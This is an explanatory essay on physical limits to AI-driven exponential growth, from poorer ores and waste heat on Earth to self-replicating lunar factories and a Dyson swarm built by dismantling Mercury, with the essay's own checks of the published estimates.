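### Poorer ores and the end of oil

Miners generally take the richest ore first. Halving the share of metal in the ore doubles the rock they must dig and crush for each tonne of metal, so the cost of mining is roughly inversely proportional to the ore grade. The ore in copper mines was about 2% copper in 1900 and is about 0.5% today. Part 1 estimates that mining enough copper for an economy five times as large would lower the grade to 0.25% and double the equipment needed per tonne of copper. For an economy ten times as large, the grade would be about 0.15% and the equipment needed per tonne would more than triple.

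Extracting scarce metals may take far more energy just below that level. In 1976 the geologist Brian Skinner argued that these metals occur in two forms, with little in between. Some of the metal sits in separate mineral grains that mills can sort from the rock. The rest is single atoms scattered through ordinary rock, which miners could extract only by breaking down the rock chemically, using an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. For copper, the boundary between the two forms is thought to lie near a concentration of 0.1%. Iron and aluminium are so common that they have no such boundary.

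Poorer ores hardly slow the early doublings because mining makes up only about 1% of output. Binder estimates that they would lower the growth rate from about 0.79 to 0.77 a year. The estimate covers only the first few doublings, and he warns that the trend for copper probably breaks down by the time the economy is ten times as large. After that, growth would depend on substitutes such as aluminium.

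Oil runs out much sooner because people burn it, whereas most of the copper ever mined is still in use. People have used about 1,570 billion barrels so far, and companies could recover about 1,500 billion more. According to Part 1, about 500 billion barrels went into building the factories, roads and equipment that now exist. Building three times as much again by the same methods would quadruple the total and use up the recoverable oil, so oil can supply two doublings at most. Transport and other everyday uses would reduce that to little more than one.

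Gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and coal much longer. A commenter on the series pointed out that chemical plants can turn either of them into liquid fuel. But burning that much coal would be disastrous for the climate, so an economy that kept growing would probably have to switch to solar or nuclear power within a few doublings. The payback time of solar power would then become the limit.

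### Eight doublings of land

A sunny site receives about 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day and night, and Binder's panels would turn about 40 of those watts into electricity. At that rate, panels covering all of the Earth's land, about 149 million square kilometres, would produce the total of 6 petawatts.

Raising energy use from today's roughly 18 terawatts to 6 petawatts would be a 333-fold increase, or a little over eight doublings. These doublings would take about 240 years at the average growth rate of the past 75 years, a little over eight years with a doubling time of one year, and four and a half months with Binder's doubling time of 16 days.

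The limit of eight doublings is lower than the 13 needed to match all the sunlight striking the Earth, because clouds reflect some of that light, most of the rest falls on the sea, and panels convert less than half of what they receive into electricity. Eight is still a high estimate, since it assumes that panels cover all the land, leaving no room for farms, forests or cities. Using only half the land would lower the limit by one doubling, and covering the oceans with floating panels would raise it by fewer than two.

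Nuclear power needs much less land, and it could have plenty of fuel if fusion works. Fusion reactors could use deuterium, a form of hydrogen found in seawater. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, estimate that the deuterium in seawater would last about 25 billion years at the present rate of energy use. If energy use grew by 15% a year, it would last less than 150 years, and the planet would become too hot long before it ran out.

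### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. A planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and a surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use this law to write the Earth's heat balance as

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

S is the sunlight reaching each square metre that faces the Sun, 1,361 watts, and A is the share of it the Earth reflects, about 0.3. The 4 is there because a sphere has four times the area of a disc with the same radius. Q is the new heat people release per square metre of the Earth's surface. On the right, T is the surface temperature, σ is a physical constant and τ accounts for the greenhouse effect.

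Without human heat, the left side is 238 watts per square metre and the average temperature, T₀, is about 288 kelvin, or 15°C. Dividing the equation with human heat by the one without it removes both τ and σ:

T/T₀ = (1 + Q/238)^(1/4)

For small amounts of heat, this means each extra watt per square metre warms the planet by about 0.3°C. Present energy use releases about 0.04 watts per square metre, which causes about 0.01°C of warming. Greenhouse gases currently trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much.

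| New heat released | Doublings from today's 20 terawatts | Watts per square metre | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 terawatts | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.06°C |
| 1 petawatt | 5.6 | 2 | 0.6°C |
| 6 petawatts | 8.2 | 12 | 3.5°C |
| 174 petawatts (equal to all sunlight striking the Earth) | 13.1 | 341 | 72°C |

These figures are probably too low. When Balbi and Lingam tested the formula on a projection for industrial regions in 2100, it gave 0.36°C, while detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. The formula leaves out effects such as melting ice, which would make the Earth darker and warmer.

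The table applies to energy that would otherwise have stayed in coal, uranium or deuterium. Power stations that use these fuels waste much of their heat. If a fusion plant turned 40% of its heat into electricity, each watt of electricity would add 2.5 watts of heat to the Earth's surface.

Solar power mostly redirects energy that would have warmed the ground anyway. It adds heat only to the extent that the panels are darker than what they cover. Suppose the ground reflects 30% of sunlight and the panels reflect 10%. For every 100 watts of sunlight, the panels then absorb 20 watts more than the ground did. If they produce 20 watts of electricity, each watt of electricity comes with one watt of added heat, and covering all the land would cause roughly the 3.5°C of warming in the table. Over ground as dark as the panels, the added heat would be zero. Solar power is therefore the cooler choice,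 but dark panels on bright desert still add heat.

### The Kelvin limit

Nachtrieb and Smith define the "Kelvin limit" as the point at which waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to 100°C. They find that this would take about 22,000 (e^10) times present energy use. If energy use grows at a rate r, it reaches the limit after 10/r years, or 67 years at 15% a year.

The division is correct, but 67 years is not a forecast, because the calculation applies the recent growth rate of data centres' electricity use, 15% a year, to all the energy that people use. If world energy supply kept growing at its 2025 rate of 1.7%, it would reach the limit in nearly 600 years. Data centres used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is about a fifth of all energy use. If only AI's energy use grew by 15% a year, it would take about 40 years to match the world's current energy use and about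 105 years to reach the limit.

The starting temperature is also wrong for this purpose, because a value of 10 for k implies that the Earth begins at about −18°C, the temperature it would have without a greenhouse effect. If the Earth starts at its real average of 15°C, water boils sooner, after 62 years. The blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) points out that the planet would become uninhabitable for people long before then. By the formula above, energy use growing at 15% a year would warm the surface by 3°C after 37 years and by 10°C after 45.

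For self-replicating industry, the equation is more useful than the 67-year figure because it can be applied to faster growth. If energy use doubled every year and came from fusion, warming would reach 10°C after ten years. Balbi and Lingam find that even growth of about 1% a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable in less than about 1,000 years.

### Grey goo

Heat would also limit the most feared kind of replicator, microscopic machines that could eat living things and turn them into more machines. The engineer Eric Drexler warned of this danger in 1986 and called it "gray goo", but nobody has built such machines.

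In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) calculated how fast nanoreplicators that eat living matter could spread. He considered a machine of about 70 million atoms that copies itself in 100 seconds, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria. If nothing slowed them down, the descendants of a single machine would consume the biosphere in about two hours. A shortage of sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower. Wind would need weeks to carry the machines around the world from one place, but someone could release them in many places at once.

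Heat is a harder limit to avoid. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicators releases 100 megajoules. In one of his examples, the Earth's average temperature reaches 27°C when the machines have converted only 0.001% of all living matter. To keep it from rising further, they must hold their total heat output constant, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Converting the rest takes 17 more doublings, or about seven months. If the machines warm the Earth by no more than 4°C, which he considered close to what climate scientists would notice immediately, they need about 20 months. Freitas concluded that people who kept watch would have time to respond.

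The computer scientist Hal Finney objected that the result depends almost entirely on the figure of 100 megajoules. Plants use 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon, and Drexler thought that 0.1 might be possible in theory. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) calculated that using 10 megajoules instead reduces the time from seven months to about three weeks. He also found the 20-month case absurd, because people would notice the loss of New York well before they noticed a change in the world's temperature.

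Peter McCluskey added that the machines wouldn't need to convert everything they destroyed. In his scenario (McCluskey, 2000, *New paper on Grey Goo problem*), they turn a tenth of the living matter into copies and shred the rest, which would let the destruction spread about ten times as fast. Both critics also doubted that early detection would be enough, and McCluskey cited AIDS and wildfires as threats that people can detect but not easily stop.

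Freitas also applied the 100 megajoules to every kilogram of living matter, although by his own account only half of it is left for the last doubling, so his times should be at least halved. The heat limit is sound physics, and it rules out a two-hour catastrophe if the machines use as much energy as he assumed. But the energy figures he considered differ by a factor of 1,000, so the warning time does too.

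### How growth on Earth would end

Erdil and Besiroglu think it very unlikely that physical limits would prevent AI from causing explosive growth, because the present economy is so far below those limits. Their argument is convincing for the beginning of such growth. But they define explosive growth as output rising by at least 30% a year, and if energy use rose at 30% a year, it would reach 6 petawatts in about 22 years.

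Economic output could keep rising after that through greater efficiency, but further doublings of the amount of machinery would have to happen off Earth. Sending solar power down from orbit would save land, but, like fusion, it would add heat to the surface, so the factories that use the power would have to move to space too. Space has enough sunlight for about 31 more doublings beyond the point where all the light that strikes the Earth is used. To use it, people would first have to pay to move industry into orbit, or find a way to build it there from local rock.

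## Building a self-copying factory on the Moon or an asteroid

Launching a whole industry from Earth would cost far too much, so most plans for industry in space start with a seed factory, a first package of equipment that builds the rest from local material. It has to dig up soil, refine it, make parts, assemble them, generate power and repair itself. A factory on the Moon that lacks a bearing has to make one or wait for the next rocket, while a factory on Earth can usually get a spare part or a technician within days.

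In *My Dastardly Plan to Colonise the Universe*, the engineer Ellery lists other difficulties. There are no manual workers, so robots have to do all the maintenance. Heavy equipment costs too much to launch, and engineers know little about the ground they would build on. The machines also have to survive vacuum, dust, radiation, tiny meteoroids and large swings in temperature. Over most of the Moon, each night lasts two weeks.

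### Closure and the import limit

Designers can measure closure by mass or by number of parts. A 100-tonne factory with 96% closure by mass can make 96 tonnes of each copy, and the other 4 tonnes have to come from Earth.

Let c be the closure and I the mass of imports that arrives each year. Every tonne of new factory contains 1 − c tonnes of imports, so the new mass M that the factories can add in a year obeys

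M ≤ I/(1 − c)

With 1,000 tonnes of imports a year and 96% closure, M is at most 25,000 tonnes, or 250 copies. This limit doesn't depend on how many factories are already working, so 10,000 factories could make no more copies in a year than 250 could.

The table starts with one 100-tonne factory. That factory and every copy can each make one new copy a year, and 1,000 tonnes of imports are available each year.

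| Closure | Imports in each copy | Most copies per year | Factories after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 100 | 1,400 |
| 96% | 4 tonnes | 250 | 3,300 |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| 99.9% | 100 kilograms | 10,000 | 76,000 |
| 100% | none | no limit from imports | 1 million |

Growth looks exponential at first in every row. At 96% closure, there are 256 factories after eight years, as many as with full closure. After that, imports run short and growth becomes linear. It could stay exponential only if imports also doubled every year, which would require about 4 million tonnes in the 21st year.

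Wear makes the limit stricter. If the imported parts last 20 years, 1,000 tonnes of imports a year can keep at most 5,000 factories running at 96% closure. Growth would stop at that number because all the imports would go into replacements.

Closure by mass can also make a design look more self-sufficient than it is. A microchip weighs a few grams, so a factory that makes no chips might still have more than 99% closure, but it can't build a working robot without imported ones. Light parts are the cheapest to send, however, so designers usually leave chip-making until last.

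### NASA's lunar factory of 1980

The most detailed early design came from a ten-week summer study that NASA sponsored in 1980. The study's report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), describes a 100-tonne seed that would unfold into a disc 120 metres across within a year of landing. It would then make 100 tonnes of its own components every working year, using about 1.7 megawatts.

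Robots would dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the factory and bring it to a chemical plant, which would separate the elements with acid. Other machines would cast parts from molten basalt, aluminium or iron and finish them with lasers. Assembly robots would put the parts together at the edge of the disc-shaped factory, which would grow outwards under a roof of solar cells. The report's engineering section, *Feasibility*, gives these masses for the seed.

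| Equipment | Mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 |
| Solar roof | 22 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Parts fabrication | 0.1–20 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4 |
| Computers | 2.2 |
| Warehouse, transport, navigation and fixed assembly robots | 3.1–4.2 |
| Total | 63–146 |

Before making detailed estimates, the team chose 100 tonnes and one year as trial values. Four Apollo missions could have landed roughly 100 tonnes, and the figure lay between earlier estimates of 15 to 107 tonnes for partly self-replicating lunar factories and 433 tonnes for an interstellar probe. The detailed estimates are consistent with that choice but too broad to confirm it. The highest estimate for parts-fabrication equipment is about 150 times the lowest, and closure depends most on this equipment.

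In the study's table, each working year takes two calendar years, presumably because the solar-powered factory stops at night. If each factory built its own copy, there would be 512 factories after ten working years, or 20 calendar years. If all the factories worked together on each new copy, each copy would start work sooner, and the number of factories would grow about 2.7-fold per working year instead of doubling. There would then be about 12,000 factories after the same 20 years, producing more than a million tonnes a year.

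#### Elements and parts

The closure of 90 to 96% sometimes attributed to the study comes from earlier work on space factories that made products other than copies of themselves. The 1980 team called the remaining 4 to 10% "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

For its own factory, the team calculated whether lunar soil contains enough of each chemical element. The soil that machines must process for every tonne of factory is

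R = O/(E × I)

where O is the element's share of the factory, I is its share of the soil (not the imports of the earlier formula) and E is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the team took as 0.93. Iron makes up 13% of the soil on the Moon's dark plains, so a factory that was half iron would need about 4 tonnes of soil per tonne. Copper makes up only 14 parts per million. A factory that was just 1% copper would need about 750 tonnes.

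The amount of soil a factory needs depends on its scarcest element. A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would need almost 3,000 tonnes of soil for each tonne of factory. The team's design used only 18 elements and needed 45 tonnes. In both cases, 2 to 14 of those tonnes would supply 90% of the factory's mass, so most of the digging would be for the remaining 10%. Avoiding rare elements or importing them can therefore greatly reduce the digging.

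A factory with the right elements may still be unable to make the right parts. Every missing part needs a machine to make it, and that machine has parts of its own. Suppose each part on the list adds k new parts on average. A list that starts with P parts then grows to P + kP + k²P + …, which equals P/(1 − k) if k is below one. The list doubles at k = 0.5, becomes ten times as long at k = 0.9, and grows without end if k is one or more.

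The list of machines needed to make other machines can end, since human industry makes all its own machines with the machines and workers it has. But human industry is enormous, and the team acknowledged that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be. To prove that 100 tonnes was enough, the team would have had to list every screw, spring and bearing in the factory and show how to make each one.

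### Growing up in stages

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes starting with a "seed" set of machines that can't copy itself. The seed weighs 7.7 tonnes and includes five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. People on Earth would control the robots remotely, despite a delay of about 2.5 seconds for a signal to travel to the Moon and back.

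The seed would build a second generation of equipment out of poor alloys, and this equipment would weigh 2.5 times as much as the original to do the same work. Each later generation would make better materials and more complicated machines. Metzger and colleagues compare this to advancing from the machinery of the 1700s to that of the 2000s, with the advantage that engineers on Earth already know how everything works.

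Earth would send electronics until lunar factories could make their own. The plan is for them to make 90% of their electronics in the third generation, 95% in the fourth, 99% in the fifth and all of them in the sixth. Generations are two years apart in the main model, which has a fast version and a slow one.

| | Full manufacturing rate | Half the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Total mass landed from Earth | 41 tonnes | 12 tonnes |
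| Industry at the end | 40,000 tonnes | 156 tonnes |
| Humanoid robots at the end | up to 100,000 | 60 |

The slow version needs less from Earth because industry stays small until it reaches full closure, so it uses few imported chips. However, this version delays large-scale growth by about eight years. In a third version, lunar industry never makes its own chips, so the mass launched from Earth grows exponentially, as the import formula implies.

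The timetable depends on how fast the printers work. Eight printers, each making half a kilogram an hour and running 70% of the time, would produce about 24 tonnes a year. The seed could then make its own mass in four months, or in about nine months with the heavier alloys. Commercial printers at the time made only 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour, and at that speed one generation could take as long as ten years to build the next. Metzger and colleagues suggest printing moulds and casting most parts in them, which is sensible because foundries already work that way.

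Location matters almost as much. Some peaks near the lunar poles could have usable sunlight about 70% of the time. Nearer the equator, where the figure is 40%, the final industry would be less than a tenth as large.

The plan is much less convincing about chips. The model includes 90 tonnes of equipment and metal for building dust-free laboratories, but treats the rising share of electronics made on the Moon as a target to meet. It assumes that after another couple of decades of progress, robots will build chip-printing machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth, where it is already extremely hard. Lunar chips could be cruder, which would help, but even simple ones need very pure materials and precise equipment. The 12 tonnes is therefore an estimate of how much we would have to land if the chip problem were solved.

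### Ellery's factory without microchips

Ellery (2025) describes a faster lunar factory in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, which discusses what traces alien machines might leave. Within six months, a 10-tonne seed grows into a 20-tonne module that draws 2 megawatts and builds two new seeds, so the number of modules triples every half year. After 13 rounds, or six and a half years, about 1.5 million modules would use 3 terawatts, roughly as much electricity as the world uses now.

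Each module would make 60 tonnes of equipment a year, three times its own mass, whereas NASA's seed would make only its own mass in a working year. Two megawatts would supply about 1,000 megajoules for each kilogram produced, while smelting a kilogram of aluminium takes about 50 megajoules of electricity, so energy doesn't explain the difference or limit production. The six-month cycle is an untested assumption about how quickly robots could mine, machine and assemble everything.

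Ellery tries to reach full closure by using as few materials as possible. Aluminium and silicon would come from the bright lunar highlands, iron and titanium from the dark plains, and nickel, cobalt and tungsten from metal-rich meteorites. The plant would recycle its acids and salts. Thorium reactors would provide power through the two-week night but make closure harder, because the factory would have to refine thorium, make graphite and extract chromium for special steels. Ellery rejects a more efficient reactor because it would need still more exotic alloys.

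Chips would be the hardest part to make, so Ellery's *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value* proposes replacing them with vacuum tubes, the glass devices that computers used before transistors. The factory would make the tubes from lunar nickel, tungsten, glass and an iron alloy, and connect them as simple neural networks. A circuit with two artificial neurons has steered a small desktop rover around obstacles.

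With vacuum tubes, a lunar workshop could make its own electronics, but the computers would be extremely heavy for their capacity. The 1980 study estimated that its factory would need about 16 billion bits of computer capacity. At one tube per bit and one gram per tube, that would weigh 16,000 tonnes, 160 times as much as the whole seed. Other kinds of memory could greatly reduce the weight. But a factory without workers needs very capable control, and with vacuum tubes that would be the hardest thing to provide.

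### Asteroids and small probes

Asteroids contain far more material than a factory on the Moon's surface could use, and some are rich in metal that needs little refining. Carbon monoxide reacts with nickel at about 55°C and with iron at higher temperature and pressure, forming a different gas with each metal. Heating each gas releases the pure metal. Carbon-rich asteroids could supply the carbon and water that are scarce in most lunar soil.

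Ellery considers asteroids a poor base for a complete factory. The necessary materials are spread across asteroids in different orbits, and gravity is so weak that loose rock, dust and liquids are hard to control. Even a little more gravity would make ordinary hoppers and furnaces much easier to use. Metzger and colleagues would also start on the Moon, then send 72 tonnes of equipment to the asteroid belt in six ships. The lunar factories would make the fuel for the trip, about 1,400 tonnes.

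*Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) proposes a more modest design, an exploration probe weighing less than 100 kilograms that could make about 70% of its own mass. It would carry the chips and other microelectronics for its copies. A machine that prints solar cells or electronics weighs more than 100 kilograms, which is more than the entire probe, and the probe would have to copy that machine too. By contrast, the smallest printers that make metal parts from a mixture of metal powder and plastic weigh less than 20 kilograms.

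At 70% closure, a 100-kilogram copy needs 30 kilograms of imported parts, so a stock of 300 kilograms would be enough for ten copies, after which reproduction would stop. Borgue and Hein estimate that the approach would be worthwhile for missions that need more than about a dozen probes. It would save launch mass, and it avoids the hardest problem by giving up unlimited growth.

### What engineers have built

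The 1980 team proposed four stages of demonstration, which are still a useful way to judge real machines.

- **Phase A:** a robot assembles a copy of itself from finished parts, and the copy does the same.
- **Phase B:** the robot also assembles other useful products.
- **Phase C:** the system makes all its own parts from metal bars, sheets and ingots.
- **Phase D:** it starts from ordinary soil and rock.

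Phase A can be almost trivial. Freitas and Gilbreath mention a robot that only has to insert a fuse into an otherwise finished copy of itself. Simple mechanical replicators existed by the late 1950s, and researchers have since built robots that assemble copies from a few prefabricated modules. According to Borgue and Hein, all the self-replicating hardware that existed in 2020 depended on ready-made parts. These machines demonstrate copying, but they don't mine or refine the materials or manufacture the parts.

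RepRap, a 3D printer, comes closer to phase C in one respect because it can print its own plastic parts. It can't make its motors, electronics or metal rods, and a person has to assemble it. Ellery's group has printed the magnetic cores of electric motors from plastic filled with iron particles, but by 2017 it had not printed a complete motor or any electronics. At that time, Ellery expected that within six years there would be a working prototype similar to RepRap but able to copy itself fully. His 2025 paper still describes the lunar factory as a proposal.

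Manufacturing in space is at an earlier stage. The International Space Station has had a commercial printer for plastic parts since 2016, and the company Planetary Resources printed an object on Earth from meteorite metal. Researchers have developed metal printers that hold powder in place without gravity. Metzger's team has used a volcano in Hawaii to test lunar excavators and small plants that extract oxygen from soil. Nobody has built a machine that completes phase C or D.

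### Who would pay to leave Earth?

Launch costs are the easiest to estimate. Metzger and colleagues use $10,000 per kilogram to low Earth orbit, and about four kilograms have to reach orbit for each kilogram that lands near a lunar pole. Launch costs for landing the 100-tonne seed would therefore be $4 billion, and for landing 12 tonnes about $0.5 billion. At the $1,500 to $2,400 per kilogram that SpaceX was advertising for its next rocket in 2012, launch costs for the 12 tonnes would be roughly $100 million.

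Those amounts exclude the costs of travel from orbit to the Moon, developing the machines and paying remote operators for years. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) recommends a staffed lunar outpost nearby, and estimates that the outpost and the industrial hardware together would take just under 30% of the civil space budgets of the space station's partner countries. Governments could fund a project on that scale, but it would cost far more than landing 12 tonnes.

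The factory also needs customers. *Applications*, another section of the 1980 report, suggests that self-replication makes most sense when people need very many similar products, other methods would take too long, and raw materials and space are available on site. Lunar steel could hardly compete with Earth-made steel on Earth, but it might compete in orbit, where the price of steel from Earth includes the launch. Cheaper rockets make the seed cheaper to send, but they also lower the price its products can sell for.

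#### Exponential output and discounting

Investors usually discount future income. At 10% a year, $100 in ten years is worth only $39 today, which makes slow space projects much less attractive. Ellery argues that self-replication overcomes this. If every machine makes two more in each generation, 13 generations produce more than two million machines. With six-month generations, output grows ninefold a year, so a 10% discount hardly matters.

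That would be right if each machine kept earning as much as the first. *Applications* gives a good reason to doubt this with its example of self-copying machines that extract gold from seawater until gold is worth very little. If customers spend the same amount in total however cheap a product becomes, total income stays flat as the machines multiply. Ellery's calculation also assumes that the first machine works. An investor would worry much more about that, and about who would own the millions of copies.

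#### Data centres in orbit

Data centres in space could become customers for space industry before anyone builds a replicator. A solar panel in constant sunlight receives almost seven times as much energy as one at a sunny site on the ground, and it needs no batteries for the night. Waste heat is manageable, because an ideal radiator at 27°C gives off about 900 watts per square metre from its two sides. A one-megawatt data centre would therefore need about 1,100 square metres of radiator, which is less than the area of its solar panels.

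The cost is harder to justify. Suppose a server draws 10 kilowatts and weighs 200 kilograms with its panels, radiators and satellite frame. At $1,500 per kilogram, the launch costs $300,000. On the ground, five years of electricity for the same server would cost about $35,000 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The electricity savings alone would cover the launch only if launch prices fell to about $175 per kilogram. The weight is a guess, and a lighter satellite would cost less to launch. Orbit would also be more attractive if companies couldn't get enough land or grid connections on Earth at any price.

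Plans for the Moon have become more ambitious in 2026. When SpaceX announced its merger with the AI company xAI in February, it set out a plan to build satellite factories on the Moon. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has also talked about von Neumann machines. A US executive order calls for the first parts of a permanent lunar outpost by 2030. These are statements of intent, and they don't show that anyone has solved the problem of closure.

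At first, a satellite factory could make heavy parts such as frames, panels and radiators from lunar material, and import the chips and its own machinery from Earth. Its output would grow only as fast as Earth sent more equipment, but each tonne of equipment could produce many tonnes of satellites.

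## Collecting the Sun's output with a swarm of satellites

A space industry that made all its own parts could keep building solar collectors until they formed a Dyson swarm around the Sun. Human energy use would have to double 44 times from its present level to equal the Sun's whole output.

In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, the physicist Freeman Dyson (1960) asked what astronomers should look for if other civilisations existed. He assumed that such a civilisation would grow until it ran short of matter and energy, and estimated that limit using our own solar system. If population and industry grew by 1% a year, they would increase by a factor of 10¹² in about 3,000 years. Jupiter contains enough material for a shell around the Sun at twice the Earth's distance, two to three metres thick and weighing two tonnes per square metre. Taking Jupiter apart would require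 as much energy as the Sun gives off in 800 years. Dyson said only that something like this might have happened elsewhere, and did not predict that people would do it.

Dyson told his critics that by a shell he had meant a loose collection of more than 100,000 objects on independent orbits, according to David Darling's online encyclopaedia. Some readers had taken the shell to be solid, which would not work. According to a calculation in an annotated copy of Dyson's paper, the Sun's gravity would squeeze a rigid shell at the Earth's distance with a pressure of about 2.4 trillion pascals, more than 20 times what perfect chemical bonds could withstand. The shell would also drift, because the gravity of a hollow shell cancels out inside it and nothing would keep the Sun at the centre. The two would eventually collide, as Live Science's *Dyson spheres could really exist* explains. Separate satellites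 don't have to support one another, so they can be thin and use ordinary materials.

### Taking Mercury apart

In a 2013 preprint, Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how fast machines could use material from Mercury to build a swarm that would power the launch of probes to other galaxies. Mercury, which is close to the Sun and rich in metal, has a mass of 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms. Separating all of that material against its own gravity would take 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun gives off in about 80 minutes.

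A sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun has an area of 4.2 × 10²² square metres. Spreading half of Mercury's mass over that area would give 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a layer of iron half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg then made the following assumptions.

- The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- A third of the sunlight that the collectors intercept reaches the machines on Mercury as useful power.
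- A tenth of that power lifts material off the planet, at 9 megajoules per kilogram to begin with. The rest goes into processing or is lost.
- Turning material into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years.
- Half the material is suitable for collectors.

New collectors send power back to Mercury, which lets the machines lift more material. Under these assumptions, the machines finish dismantling Mercury in 31 years and 85 days, and remove most of the planet in the last four years.

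The five-year delay has the largest effect on this result. Over five years, one square kilometre of collectors supplies enough energy to lift the material for about 670 more square kilometres, so growth depends mainly on how long that material takes to become working collectors. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time in a simplified version of the model. This version keeps the energy needed for lifting at 9 megajoules per kilogram throughout, so it doesn't exactly reproduce the published figure.

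| Assumption changed | Time to remove Mercury |
|---|---|
| None | 36 years |
| Processing takes one year | 10 years |
| Processing takes ten years | 63 years |
| The project starts with 100 square kilometres of panels | 31 years |
| A hundredth of the power is used for lifting | 59 years |

Doubling the delay adds slightly more time than cutting the lifting power to a tenth. Armstrong and Sandberg concluded that the exact figures matter little, as long as each batch of collectors can supply the power to make the next. That is true of most of the numbers they list, but the five years also have to cover everything the list leaves out. Mines, refineries, launchers and power receivers would have to multiply as fast as the collectors, which double about every eight months in the simplified model. That rate is within the range of Binder's more speculative estimates for an automated economy on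 Earth, but nobody has designed the equivalent industry for Mercury.

The final years are especially demanding, because removing most of Mercury in four years would require machines to lift roughly 30 kilograms a second from every square metre of its surface. *Review and viability of a Dyson swarm* describes a far smaller project, a swarm based around Mars, and estimates that it could match the world's 2019 power use of 18 terawatts within fifty years.

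### The heat problem

Most of the power sent to Mercury would turn into heat, and the planet's surface would warm until it radiated heat as fast as it received it, at a temperature of

T = (H/σA)^(1/4)

Here H is the heat in watts, A is Mercury's surface area of 7.4 × 10¹³ square metres, and σ is the same constant as in the Earth's heat balance.

Towards the end of the 31 years, the swarm would be sending Mercury about 10²⁴ watts. If only 10% of that became heat, the surface would reach about 12,000 kelvin, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that only a tenth of the power is used for lifting material. If the other nine tenths became heat, Mercury's surface would reach about 21,500 kelvin. They mention a concern about cooling Mercury's core during the work, but not this surface heating.

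No machine could operate at such temperatures. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post about the objection, notes that rock and iron melt at around 2,000 kelvin and boil at around 3,000, and that the most heat-resistant known material melts at about 4,000. Refrigeration wouldn't help, because the hot side of the refrigerator would melt too. The equipment receiving the power would probably get hottest.

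Critics have also argued that the plan breaks the second law of thermodynamics, because mirrors cannot make Mercury hotter than the Sun's surface. That limit is real for mirrors, which could deliver at most about 5 × 10²¹ watts to the planet. Sandberg replied that the collectors would first convert sunlight into electricity or microwaves, which are not subject to the limit. That meets the objection, but the power still turns into heat when it arrives.

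The same formula gives how quickly Mercury could be dismantled if its surface had to radiate away the waste heat. At 1,000 kelvin, the surface radiates 4.2 × 10¹⁸ watts. If this waste heat is nine tenths of the power supplied, the remaining tenth, 4.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, lifts material, and removing the planet takes about 120,000 years. The table also includes the case where half the power goes into lifting.

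| Highest surface temperature | Nine tenths of the power becomes heat | Half the power becomes heat |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kelvin | 120,000 years | 14,000 years |
| 2,000 kelvin | 7,600 years | 850 years |
| 3,000 kelvin | 1,500 years | 170 years |
| 4,000 kelvin | 480 years | 53 years |

These times are too short because they assume that Mercury's surface stays the same size. Allowing for the shrinking surface would lengthen each by about two thirds, so 120,000 years would become 200,000. The times in the bottom rows would also require machines that work on boiling rock.

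*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* finds that the project would reach its heat limit after about two decades. At 1,000 kelvin, the simplified model gives a similar date, and by then the machines would have removed only a few millionths of the planet. Nearly all the work in the original schedule comes after the equipment would overheat.

### Ways round the heat

The blog post discusses several ways to keep Mercury cool. Pumping the heat underground would help only briefly, because heat would travel only about 25 metres through rock in a decade. Even if machines could spread the heat evenly through the whole planet, the Sun's full output would warm it by about 2 kelvin a second.

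Larger radiators would work in principle. Orbital rings, which are structures circling Mercury, could support pipes that carry heat away from the surface. But radiating 9 × 10²³ watts at 1,000 kelvin would require radiators with about 200,000 times Mercury's surface area, and building them would be an enormous project in itself.

Another idea is to release most of the heat away from the planet's surface. Machines would throw rock a few hundred metres up, and heavy satellites would catch it as they flew past. Most of the impact heat would stay in the satellites, which could radiate it away from the planet. The post estimates an energy efficiency of about a half, but leaves open how large the satellites would have to be to survive the impacts.

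It also considers using the heat to boil the planet. If the Sun's full output reached Mercury, the surface would approach 97,000 kelvin and iron atoms would move fast enough to escape. But delivering that much power requires a nearly finished swarm, and the escaping gas would still have to be collected.

### Thin films and asteroids

Using less material would be much easier. A swarm at Mercury's distance made of film weighing one gram per square metre would have a mass of 4.2 × 10¹⁹ kilograms, about 1/7,800 of the planet's. With the planet's surface at 1,000 kelvin and nine tenths of the power becoming heat, machines could lift that much material off the planet in about 26 years. The asteroid belt contains about 2.4 × 10²¹ kilograms, far more than the swarm would need. The table compares this film with heavier collectors covering the same area.

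| Collector | Mass per square metre | Share of the asteroid belt's mass | Time to lift from Mercury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very thin film | 1 gram | 2% | 26 years |
| Iron film a thousandth of a millimetre thick | 8 grams | 14% | 200 years |
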